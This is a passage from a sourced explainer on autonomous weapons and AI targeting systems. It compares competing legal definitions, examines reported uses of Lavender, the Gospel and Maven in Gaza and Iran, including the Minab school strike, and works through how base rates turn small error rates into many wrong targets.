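# Autonomous weapons and the automation of lethal decisions, from drone targeting to automatic nuclear retaliation

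## What makes a weapon autonomous

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human action. The idea is older than current artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself, dates from the early 1990s. Software can now recognise many more kinds of target and does more of the work that leads up to an attack. Armies use AI systems to identify people and buildings as possible targets, and they use small drones that steer themselves into a target after losing contact with the pilot. Some strategists have proposed that an AI system should launch a state's nuclear retaliation if the state's leaders are dead or have no time left to decide.

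Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts certain kinds of arms. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) reported in September 2026, and in November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). These governments have no single binding definition of an autonomous weapon. The choice of definition determines which weapons need special review and which ones a future treaty could restrict.

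### The steps of an attack

In a strike on an artillery gun at the edge of a wood, the attacker has to find an object there, identify it as a gun, track it if it moves, select it from the possible targets, decide to attack it, strike, and assess the damage. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

A machine can do some version of nearly every step in an attack. To find targets, Ukraine's battlefield software Delta draws on drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The paper calls automatic target recognition routine in Ukraine. Software can also assign targets to particular drones. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air and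 destroys itself on its target), had terminal guidance, an onboard system that steered the drone over the last stretch of flight and kept it on a target its operator had already selected, even if the link to the operator failed. The recognition software that found the target can also help assess the damage.

The public evidence does not settle whether any weapon in service perceives, selects and engages targets in sequence with no operator involved. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites reports that the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence has called autonomous, can do this. Bondar and Mande write in one passage that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia is closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

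Definitions of autonomous weapons focus on how targets are selected and how attacks are decided. In a remotely piloted strike, a person looks at a specific target, such as a gun, and approves an attack on it. The person who activates an autonomous weapon decides earlier and more generally, approving an attack on some kind of object within some area and period. The weapon's sensors then register heat, shape, movement or speed, and its software compares the readings with a target profile, the set of sensor features that it treats as marking a target. A match leads to an attack. The operator may therefore not know exactly which object the weapon will strike, or when (Outlook India, 2026).

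A decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a computer vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects in view but cannot act on them. Whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon has little to do with how sophisticated its software is. A very capable model is still decision support if it only drafts target lists for an officer, and a crude sensor wired to a warhead may be an autonomous weapon. The same recognition model can serve in either role, depending on whether its output goes to a screen or to the weapon's steering and fuse. For that reason, the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* recommends stating which functions of a system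 are autonomous and within what limits, instead of attaching one label to the whole.

### Human in, on and out of the loop

The most common labels describe a person's place in the sequence. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The Altius drone, made by the American firm Anduril, reportedly works this way. It can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort.

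With a human on the loop, a person can only interrupt the weapon. For example, when the crew of a warship sets the Goalkeeper, a Dutch-built anti-missile gun, to automatic, it detects incoming missiles by radar and fires unless somebody stops it. The Dutch peace organisation PAX explains in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that older defensive systems of this sort caused relatively little alarm because their target profiles are fixed and simple (a projectile in the sky), and the user is close by, can see the surroundings change and can switch the system off.

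When a human is out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after activation. For example, the Harpy's operator launched it towards an area, and it attacked a radar there when it detected one.

These labels are useful shorthand, but states have never agreed on them as legal categories, and they do not match official definitions well. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, equates the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon with "human out of the loop". Yet that definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, which most people would describe as on the loop. The label also depends on how a military chooses to use the weapon, and a commander can change that without altering the hardware. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", its chief executive described a human in the loop, and the drone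 can reportedly carry out the whole mission by itself.

Officials do not use the phrases consistently either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" never appeared in US Defense Department policy. By April 2026 the phrase had entered American targeting doctrine, where it means that a human initiates actions, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A person who initiates an operation has not necessarily approved each attack within it. The doctrine envisages moving to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", a statement that does not specify which decisions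 are critical.

### Three definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, has the broadest definition of the three: a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence or harm people to meet this definition.

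The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. The revision removed the word "human" before "operator", but software does not count as an operator because the directive defines an operator as a person. Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law at Exeter, notes the definition of an operator in a footnote to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), which also compares the competing definitions of autonomous weapons.

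The directive also defines a second class, semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Pentagon's examples of such groups are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. This limit can be difficult to apply. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to seek cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the wording may change.

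Paragraph 25 of the GGE report of 4 September 2026 gives the most elaborate characterisation, under which an autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of" identifying a target, selecting it, and engaging it so that "loss of life" follows, all without intervention by a human operator. Several of these words changed late. The provisional text of November 2024 required a system only to "identify and/or select" a target, so either function was enough (Congressional Research Service, 2025), whereas the final text requires both. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from that December, used the phrase "functionally integrated combination". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the characterisation as workable, but that paper dates from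 August and concerned the July draft.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari objects to the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the older wording the station was not part of the weapon. The new wording is looser. In a networked force, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a program elsewhere may validate it as a target, and the nearest launcher may fire. An hour later, different machines may fill each role. On this reading, nobody can say in advance exactly which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon. The GGE's Chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing. Sari has the stronger argument on the wording alone, since "functionally integrated" suggests that somebody designed the parts to work as one weapon,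 and "operating together" does not.

Read literally, "capable of" could also cover a sensor merely because it might one day feed a targeting cycle that includes an autonomous weapon, and Sari notes that the sensor might then need the legal review that states must give to new weapons. The phrase also affects weapons with an autonomous mode that their owners leave switched off. Before the Group adopted the report, the Chair recorded an understanding of the phrase. According to an unofficial, automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters. A drone like the Altius would then seem to qualify even if its operator approves every attack. It remains uncertain how much modification a weapon can need and still count as capable. A drone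 that needs only a changed setting seems to count, but one that needs new recognition software, which a technician could load in the field, is harder to classify.

The analysts Bondar and Mande want to widen the American definition to include the software that directs a force as well as the munition, because that software increasingly makes the choice that matters. Their proposal still requires that the software select and engage targets without further human intervention. But they add that any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill" would fall within the directive's scope. That is much broader, because plenty of decision-support software can lead to a kill with a person in between.

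### Four weapons, three answers

| Weapon | ICRC | US Defense Department | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine with a pressure fuse | Yes, a very simple one | Outside the directive | Doubtful |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Yes | Yes, operator-supervised | Yes, if it can kill |
| Remotely piloted drone | No | No | No, unless it has an autonomous mode |
| Drone that picks its own aim point | Depends on what the operator selected | Depends on what the operator selected | Depends on what the operator selected |

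A landmine has a target profile, though a poor one, since it responds to any sufficient weight on a plate. After a soldier arms it, no human chooses the victim. TRENDS Research & Advisory therefore counts mines among autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's wording leads to the same result. The ICRC also wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, a phrase also found in the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The US Department of Defense avoids the question by excluding mines from the scope of its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under paragraph 25, whether a mine counts as autonomous depends on whether a switch that closes under a boot has "identified" and "selected" anything. That seems a stretch, although the case would be stronger for a mine that distinguishes a tank from a lorry by its sound.

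The ship's gun is an autonomous weapon under all three definitions. A sailor who supervises it has not intervened until he presses the stop button. The only real doubt comes from "loss of life" in paragraph 25, because shooting down a missile kills nobody. The Chair's reading removes most of that doubt, because a gun that could also shoot down a crewed aircraft is capable of killing. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 US directive still exempts some operator-supervised defensive systems from senior review if they target equipment and not people.

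The definitions agree that a remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon as long as the pilot selects the target and fires, even if software keeps the aircraft level or flies it home.

Drones that pick their own aim point are hard to classify. Investigators believe a Russian drone did this in a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. If an operator selects a particular lorry and the software steers for its engine, a person has selected the target and the drone is at most semi-autonomous. The classification is less clear if the operator directs the drone towards a depot and the software chooses one of the fuel tanks there. The machine selected the target if the target was the tank, but only chose where to hit it if the target was the depot. The Chair's recorded understanding helps somewhat by distinguishing a group of targets that the attacking personnel have themselves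 determined, such as one formation, from a class of objects within which the system chooses. Setting a class does not take a weapon outside paragraph 25. An operator who specifies "those two tanks" has therefore selected the targets, while one who specifies "any fuel tank" has left the selection to the system. A depot with a dozen tanks lies somewhere between, and none of the three definitions specifies how small a group has to be to count as a human selection.

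### Why militaries want autonomy

The most immediate reason to make a weapon autonomous is jamming. A drone that depends on a radio link to its pilot may fall or drift off course when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts that link. But jamming by itself justifies less autonomy than its advocates sometimes suggest, because a drone can navigate by camera, or hold on to a target that a person chose before the link failed, without selecting a target itself. Under the 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost contact was not to engage targets that no operator had selected. The pressure for more autonomy arises when the link fails before anyone has seen a target, because the drone is then wasted unless it can search on its own.

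Another reason to automate weapons is to save labour. According to CSIS, a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, typically takes three to six people, including the pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If one person could direct many drones at once, the number of trained crews would no longer limit the number of attacks, but that person could not examine every target with the same care.

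Speed matters most in defence against missiles, where a crew may have only seconds to respond. The American doctrine of April 2026 extends this argument to war in general and suggests that the pace of future fighting "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast, partly about what adversaries will do.

Cost is a weaker argument for autonomy than it appears. Bondar and Mande note that rescuing the two crew members of an American F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026 took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. This is a good argument for taking people out of aircraft, but remote control also does that. Autonomy saves money mainly by reducing the number of operators. It also brings risks, including hacking, unexpected interactions with the surroundings and unintended attacks.

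### Nuclear terms

Nuclear forces follow a similar sequence of steps but use different terms. Early warning, which corresponds to the finding and identifying steps, is the detection of an attack while the missiles are still on their way. Satellites register the heat of a launch, and radars pick up the warheads later. A first strike tries to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A second strike is retaliation by forces that have survived an attack, often submarines, because they are hard to find. The nuclear command system, called NC3 in the United States, consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine close to the coast can take much less, so leaders who want to launch before impact have only minutes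 to decide. A dead-hand system launches the retaliation, or releases the authority to launch it, when those leaders cannot act.

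## How software produces lists of targets

A planned air strike usually begins as an entry on a list. Intelligence staff identify a person, a building or a piece of equipment, gather evidence that it is a lawful military target, and pass the entry to a commander, who decides whether to attack. Doing this by hand is slow, which can limit how many targets an air force strikes. Decision-support systems raise that limit because they search far more data than a staff could read and can propose thousands of targets.

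Israel used systems of this kind in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States used one in its 2026 war with Iran. Most public detail about the Israeli systems comes from officers who spoke anonymously. *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war. Fortune (2024) reported that the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, which ran the investigation, shared the accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny the central claims.

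### From surveillance data to a score

The officers said the Lavender software analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

To produce these scores, the army gave the software data about known members of the two groups. The software learned which characteristics, or features, those people had in common and then looked for the same features in the rest of the population. A person with several suggestive features gets a high score, even if no single feature would prove membership.

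Lavender's actual features are not public, but a 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, gives some idea of what they might be. The book, which Abraham attributes to the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, never names Lavender. It proposes a "target machine" that would use hundreds or thousands of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. People would choose the first features, and the machine would later find more by itself. Changes of phone and address become less reliable signals in a war, when bombing drives ordinary families from their homes and, as one officer pointed out, people constantly lose their phones or hand them to relatives.

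The training data may have caused errors too. A source who worked with the data science team said the data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software that learns from rescue workers' phone records will treat their calling patterns as a sign of militancy and give other rescue workers high scores. People checking the results may not notice the problem if they use the same loose definition of an operative. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

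A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said most of the mistakes happened because a Hamas member would give his phone to his son, his brother or a stranger, and the software would go on treating whoever carried it as the Hamas member.

### Choosing the threshold

Software that scores people produces a list of targets only after someone chooses a cut-off score. A colonel who ran Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described this step in a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He said that his unit's system rated people by how closely they resembled known militants, and that "we rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the final decisions, and that the army first used the system in May 2021, when it helped to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. The lecture is good evidence that Israel had software for ranking people, because a serving officer gave it,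 but it took place before the war and so does not show how the army used the software after October 2023.

According to the officers, the army needed names because it had changed its policy. In earlier wars it bombed only senior commanders in their family homes, and an officer had to cross-check by hand the evidence that the man was a senior member, find his address and establish when he was at home. That was possible for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army extended this policy to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it did not know who most of them were.

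About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that the software was right about affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. The officers therefore cited an error rate of about 10 per cent. That figure follows from the software's precision, the share of marked people who really are targets, and is not its false positive rate.

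The 90 per cent figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, Abraham's article describes it in one place as accuracy in identifying people affiliated with Hamas and in another as accuracy in identifying members of its military wing. These groups differ because Hamas also ran a government with many civilian employees. Second, the sample tested the list at the threshold in force that day, and B. said the threshold later changed. On days when too few people scored high enough, officers attacked at a lower threshold, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more targets. When the army defined an operative more broadly, the list began to fill with police and civil defence personnel. Lowering a threshold normally lets in weaker cases, so the early sample may overstate the accuracy of later lists.

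At its peak Lavender marked about 37,000 people, roughly 1.6 per cent of Gaza's population, as potential targets. This figure does not measure how many people were attacked or killed. The IDF says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, so the size of the list does not show that the army inflated it. The dispute is about who was on the list and what happened to them.

### From a name to a strike

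The officers said that after the army approved the lists, only one human check on a junior target's identity remained. An officer listened to confirm that the target was male, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human". The check could reveal that a woman was carrying a militant's phone, but not that a male target was a civilian.

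Other programs then tracked the listed people so that they could be attacked. One, called Where's Daddy?, tracked thousands of them at once and alerted a targeting officer when one entered his family home. The surveillance system could easily link each person to a house, so the men were easiest to find at home, usually with their families. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative in one day because the number of attacks had dropped.

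The officers also said that the army set a limit on how many civilians it could kill in a strike on each target. One source said that the limit was 20 for each junior militant in the first weeks, and another said 15. The army authorised more than 100 on several occasions for a battalion or brigade commander. B. recalled that the limit for junior militants fell to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult when the whole family was home, and then rose again. Abraham also reported that software often wrongly estimated how many civilians were in each house, and that some bombs destroyed a house after the target had left because nobody had checked in real time.

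Three officers said that the air force used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save the expensive guided ones. A junior militant in a tower block might therefore escape attack, while one in a house of a few floors would die with everybody inside. If an attack did not go ahead, officers moved on to the next target because, as one put it, another 36,000 were waiting.

United Nations figures fit part of this account. In the first month, 6,120 of the dead came from 1,340 families, which suggests that many strikes killed several members of the same family. The figures do not show whether software had picked the houses.

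### Buildings

A second system, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), marks buildings and other structures. It became widely known in November 2023 through +972 Magazine's investigation *'A mass assassination factory'*, named after a former intelligence officer's description of what the system made possible. The passage reprinted in Longreads' *A mass assassination factory* (2023) describes software that generates targets "almost automatically", far faster than before.

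*Expedient or Reckless?*, a 2024 legal analysis in Opinio Juris, treats the Gospel as an aggregator that combines satellite images, phone data and informants' reports to identify places that might be relevant to a person of interest. In Gaza, such a place would quite probably be the person's family home.

The anonymous sources disagree about how well the army knew the number of civilians a strike would harm. In the 2023 investigation, one said that the army knew exactly how many civilians an attack on any home would harm. In the 2024 investigation, B. said that in the first week officers "didn't really count people" because they could not tell who was at home. Different units may have worked differently, or one of the sources may have generalised from what he saw.

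### The Israeli military's account

The IDF (2024) published its own description of both systems that June and last updated it on 19 October 2026. The IDF says it is completely false that the systems use AI to select strike targets autonomously, or that the army uses them to attack targets in breach of international law.

According to this account, the process starts with intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised. Habsora, which the army first used operationally in 2021, combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects that an analyst might examine for a link to an armed group. Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references intelligence from several sources about operatives in Gaza. It is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and being in it is not enough to identify a person as a target.

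An analyst must then examine the suggestion and its sources independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. The target then goes to other specialists and finally to an operational commander, who weighs operational, legal and humanitarian considerations. The people who identify a target do not decide whether to strike it. Each strike needs its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm, and the IDF says its procedures do not permit approving strikes by category. It argues that the tools make errors less likely because they give the analyst more of the relevant intelligence.

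When the Lavender story broke, the army's spokesman Nadav Shoshani made a similar case, saying that every target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander. Space War quoted him but questioned his distinction between a database and a list of targets, arguing that a database of purported Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. That is a fair point about the word "database", but it does not show that officers skipped the approvals.

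The two sides may disagree partly because they are describing different things. Opinio Juris argues that aggregating data is not the same as analysing it, and that such tools could be a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if enough analysts then studied each recommendation. Lavender could be an ordinary database under official procedures and still be used as a kill list by officers in a hurry. That doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because the officers said the army itself gave permission to adopt the lists and allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths for each rank of target. The IDF says that its rules allow neither.

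The IDF statement also mostly describes rules in the present tense. It does not specify which orders applied in October and November 2023, or discuss scores, thresholds or the hand-checked sample. The evidence against it is limited too, because the numbers rest on the officers' word. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, two gave the limits on civilian deaths, and one gave the figure of 20 seconds. Both sides agree that the tools exist and help analysts find targets, but neither has published the records that could settle the matter, such as the results of the sample or a log of who approved each strike and how long approval took.

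### Maven

The American system handles more of the steps after someone has found a target. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then took over as the main industrial partner. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting software platform.

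Maven's data comes from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to Maven. Image-recognition models search the live video and satellite feeds, and each possible target appears on the user's screen in a yellow box. A person reviews the label. The user can then select the target, see nearby aircraft or missiles, and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software ranks the options. After the user orders a strike, the same screen shows its effects.

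According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, this took eight or nine separate systems before Maven, and people moved detections from one to another by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, estimated that staff spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Much of the speed therefore comes from removing clerical work, which is easier to defend than removing judgement.

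Language models also let analysts using Palantir's platform question the data in ordinary language, search uploaded documents and ask for possible courses of action. An anonymous official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Until now Maven has relied on Anthropic's model Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Neither restriction would stop a model from helping to draft a target list for a person to approve.

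Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. The users include American regional commands, intelligence agencies and NATO allies. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

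### A thousand targets in a day

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. But according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the targets came from a list that Central Command had long maintained. Maven would therefore have mattered more for sorting the list and matching each target to a weapon than for finding new targets.

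The pace then dropped to between 300 and 500 targets a day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days, or about 340 a day. An analyst told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that the Americans had engaged "as many as 1,000 targets per day", which was the peak rather than the average.

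It is harder to establish how much of this was due to Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance during the war (Al-Monitor, 2026). Stanley later told a conference that the operation had used Maven to conduct strikes across the whole battle space, and Breaking Defense reported that Defense Department users used 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) a day. That figure shows heavy use, but not how many targets the software proposed, how many of those targets people rejected, or how many proposals were wrong.

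### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon investigated but has not released its report. In October 2026 its officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Public knowledge of the findings comes mainly from a single source, a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with current and former officials, which many other outlets have repeated.

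The error began long before the war, according to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and American databases still listed the site as military. By about 2017, walls and entrances separated the school from the compound, and images from the next year showed bright paint and a football field. In 2019, an American analyst noted changes at the site in a system separate from the main targeting database, but nobody updated the main entry.

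Time pressure made the old entry more dangerous. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list. With Maven, they did much of that work in minutes, according to the officials' account in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that study how to avoid civilian harm, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

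Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said the function had already found some anomalies. Its addition suggests that staff had been relying on a check that Maven did not then perform, though it does not prove that the old software malfunctioned.

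Bloomberg reported that the investigators found over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, alongside old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. They did not find that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same distinction and notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported the published conclusion of a UN-backed fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. That finding about American responsibility does not depend on Maven's role.

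The mistakes at Minab and in Gaza had different causes. If the Israeli officers are right, Lavender wrongly labelled some civilians as militants based on phone records and other data. At Minab, a person had labelled the site correctly years earlier, but the label was out of date. More accurate image recognition would help prevent mistakes like the one at Minab only if somebody used it to recheck targets already on the list.

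### Approving a longer list

Other armed forces are moving the same way. In Britain, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the government's targeting plans because of the risks to human control and to civilians. It also objects that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether new software had made its strikes more or less accurate. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns more generally that as these tools become normal, armed forces risk giving up human consideration for speed.

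A faster supply of targets changes the approving officer's job. He receives a finished entry, so he starts from the conclusion and has to look for reasons to doubt it, whereas building the case by hand would have shown him where the evidence was thin. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At one hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, or 37 ten-hour days for 100 analysts. Opinio Juris's defence of these tools depends on an army being willing to spend an hour on each name.

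The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 staff. Many of those 2,000 presumably moved data around, work that can be cut without harm. The published comparison covers output and staffing but not how often either cell chose the wrong target, though CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. As a rough illustration, if 20 people had been on duty throughout the first day in Iran, they would have had less than half an hour of one person's time for each of 1,000 targets, to cover checking and all their other work.

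Much of the judgement also moves from the individual strike to rules set beforehand. In the Gaza account, somebody chose a threshold, a limit on civilian deaths and a rule about male voices, and officers then applied these to thousands of people. One careless rule can do more damage than many careless approvals of single strikes, but it is also easier to correct if somebody is measuring the results.

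Some of the officers defended the arrangement. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought that in wartime it was worth an analyst's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. B.'s argument has some force, since grief and anger do distort decisions. But it supports using the software to restrain people, for instance by requiring both the score and an analyst to agree, rather than to replace the analyst.

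The officers said they lowered the threshold when the list ran short and added more people to the tracking software when attacks slowed. Their superiors were asking for a certain number of targets, which the software could always supply. In principle, a longer list should instead let commanders be more selective, because they lose little by rejecting a doubtful target.

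## How small error rates become many wrong targets

Israeli officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. The accuracy of such a list depends on both the software and how many of the people it scores are real targets. When targets are rare, software that hardly ever marks the wrong person can still produce thousands of wrong names, because it scores so many people who aren't targets.

### From error rates to precision

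A system's sensitivity is the share of real targets that it marks. Its false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it marks. Its precision is the share of marked people who are real targets. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of real targets in the population.

In an invented example, software scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters, so the base rate is 3 per cent. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent, it marks 27,000 of the fighters. With a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent, it also marks 2,910 of the 970,000 other people. The list has 29,910 names, and its precision is 27,000 divided by 29,910, or about 90 per cent. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, the general formula is:

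precision = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose the army then wants more names and lowers the threshold.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 2% |
| Fighters marked | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Others marked | 2,910 | 19,400 |
| Precision | about 90% | about 59% |

Even with a false positive rate of 2 per cent, the change adds only 1,500 fighters to the list, along with 16,490 other people. About 8 per cent of the new names are fighters, a far lower share than in the list as a whole.

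The base rate matters as much as the threshold. If the same software, at the strict threshold, scored a million people of whom only 3,000 were fighters, it would mark 2,700 fighters and 2,991 others, so more than half of the people on the list would not be fighters. An army therefore cannot measure precision in one district and assume it holds in the next. Precision can also fall during a campaign if the army keeps scoring the same population while fighters die or leave.

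People often overlook base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, illustrates this with breast cancer screening. Suppose 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, and the scan detects 80 per cent of cancers but wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy women. Only about 7 per cent of the women who test positive would have the disease. Software that looks for intruders in computer networks has the same problem, because nearly all network activity is harmless. Stefan Axelsson described this in 2000, but Erbacher argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that the field still had no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate must be.

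SKYNET, a programme of the American National Security Agency, searched the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for patterns that resembled those of known terrorists. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), leaked slides gave a false positive rate of 0.008 per cent in some cases and 0.18 per cent in others. Across 55 million people, the lower rate would wrongly flag about 4,400 people and the higher rate about 99,000. These figures do not show that any of those people were attacked, and SC Magazine thought it unlikely that the algorithm was killing thousands of innocents.

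More attacks can also mean more mistakes, even if precision improves. A force that strikes 100 targets with 95 per cent precision hits five wrong ones, while a force that strikes 1,000 with 98 per cent precision hits 20. The error rate of the American strikes on Iran is not public. If it were 1 per cent, at least 130 of the 13,000 or more targets would have been wrong.

### What the calculation leaves out

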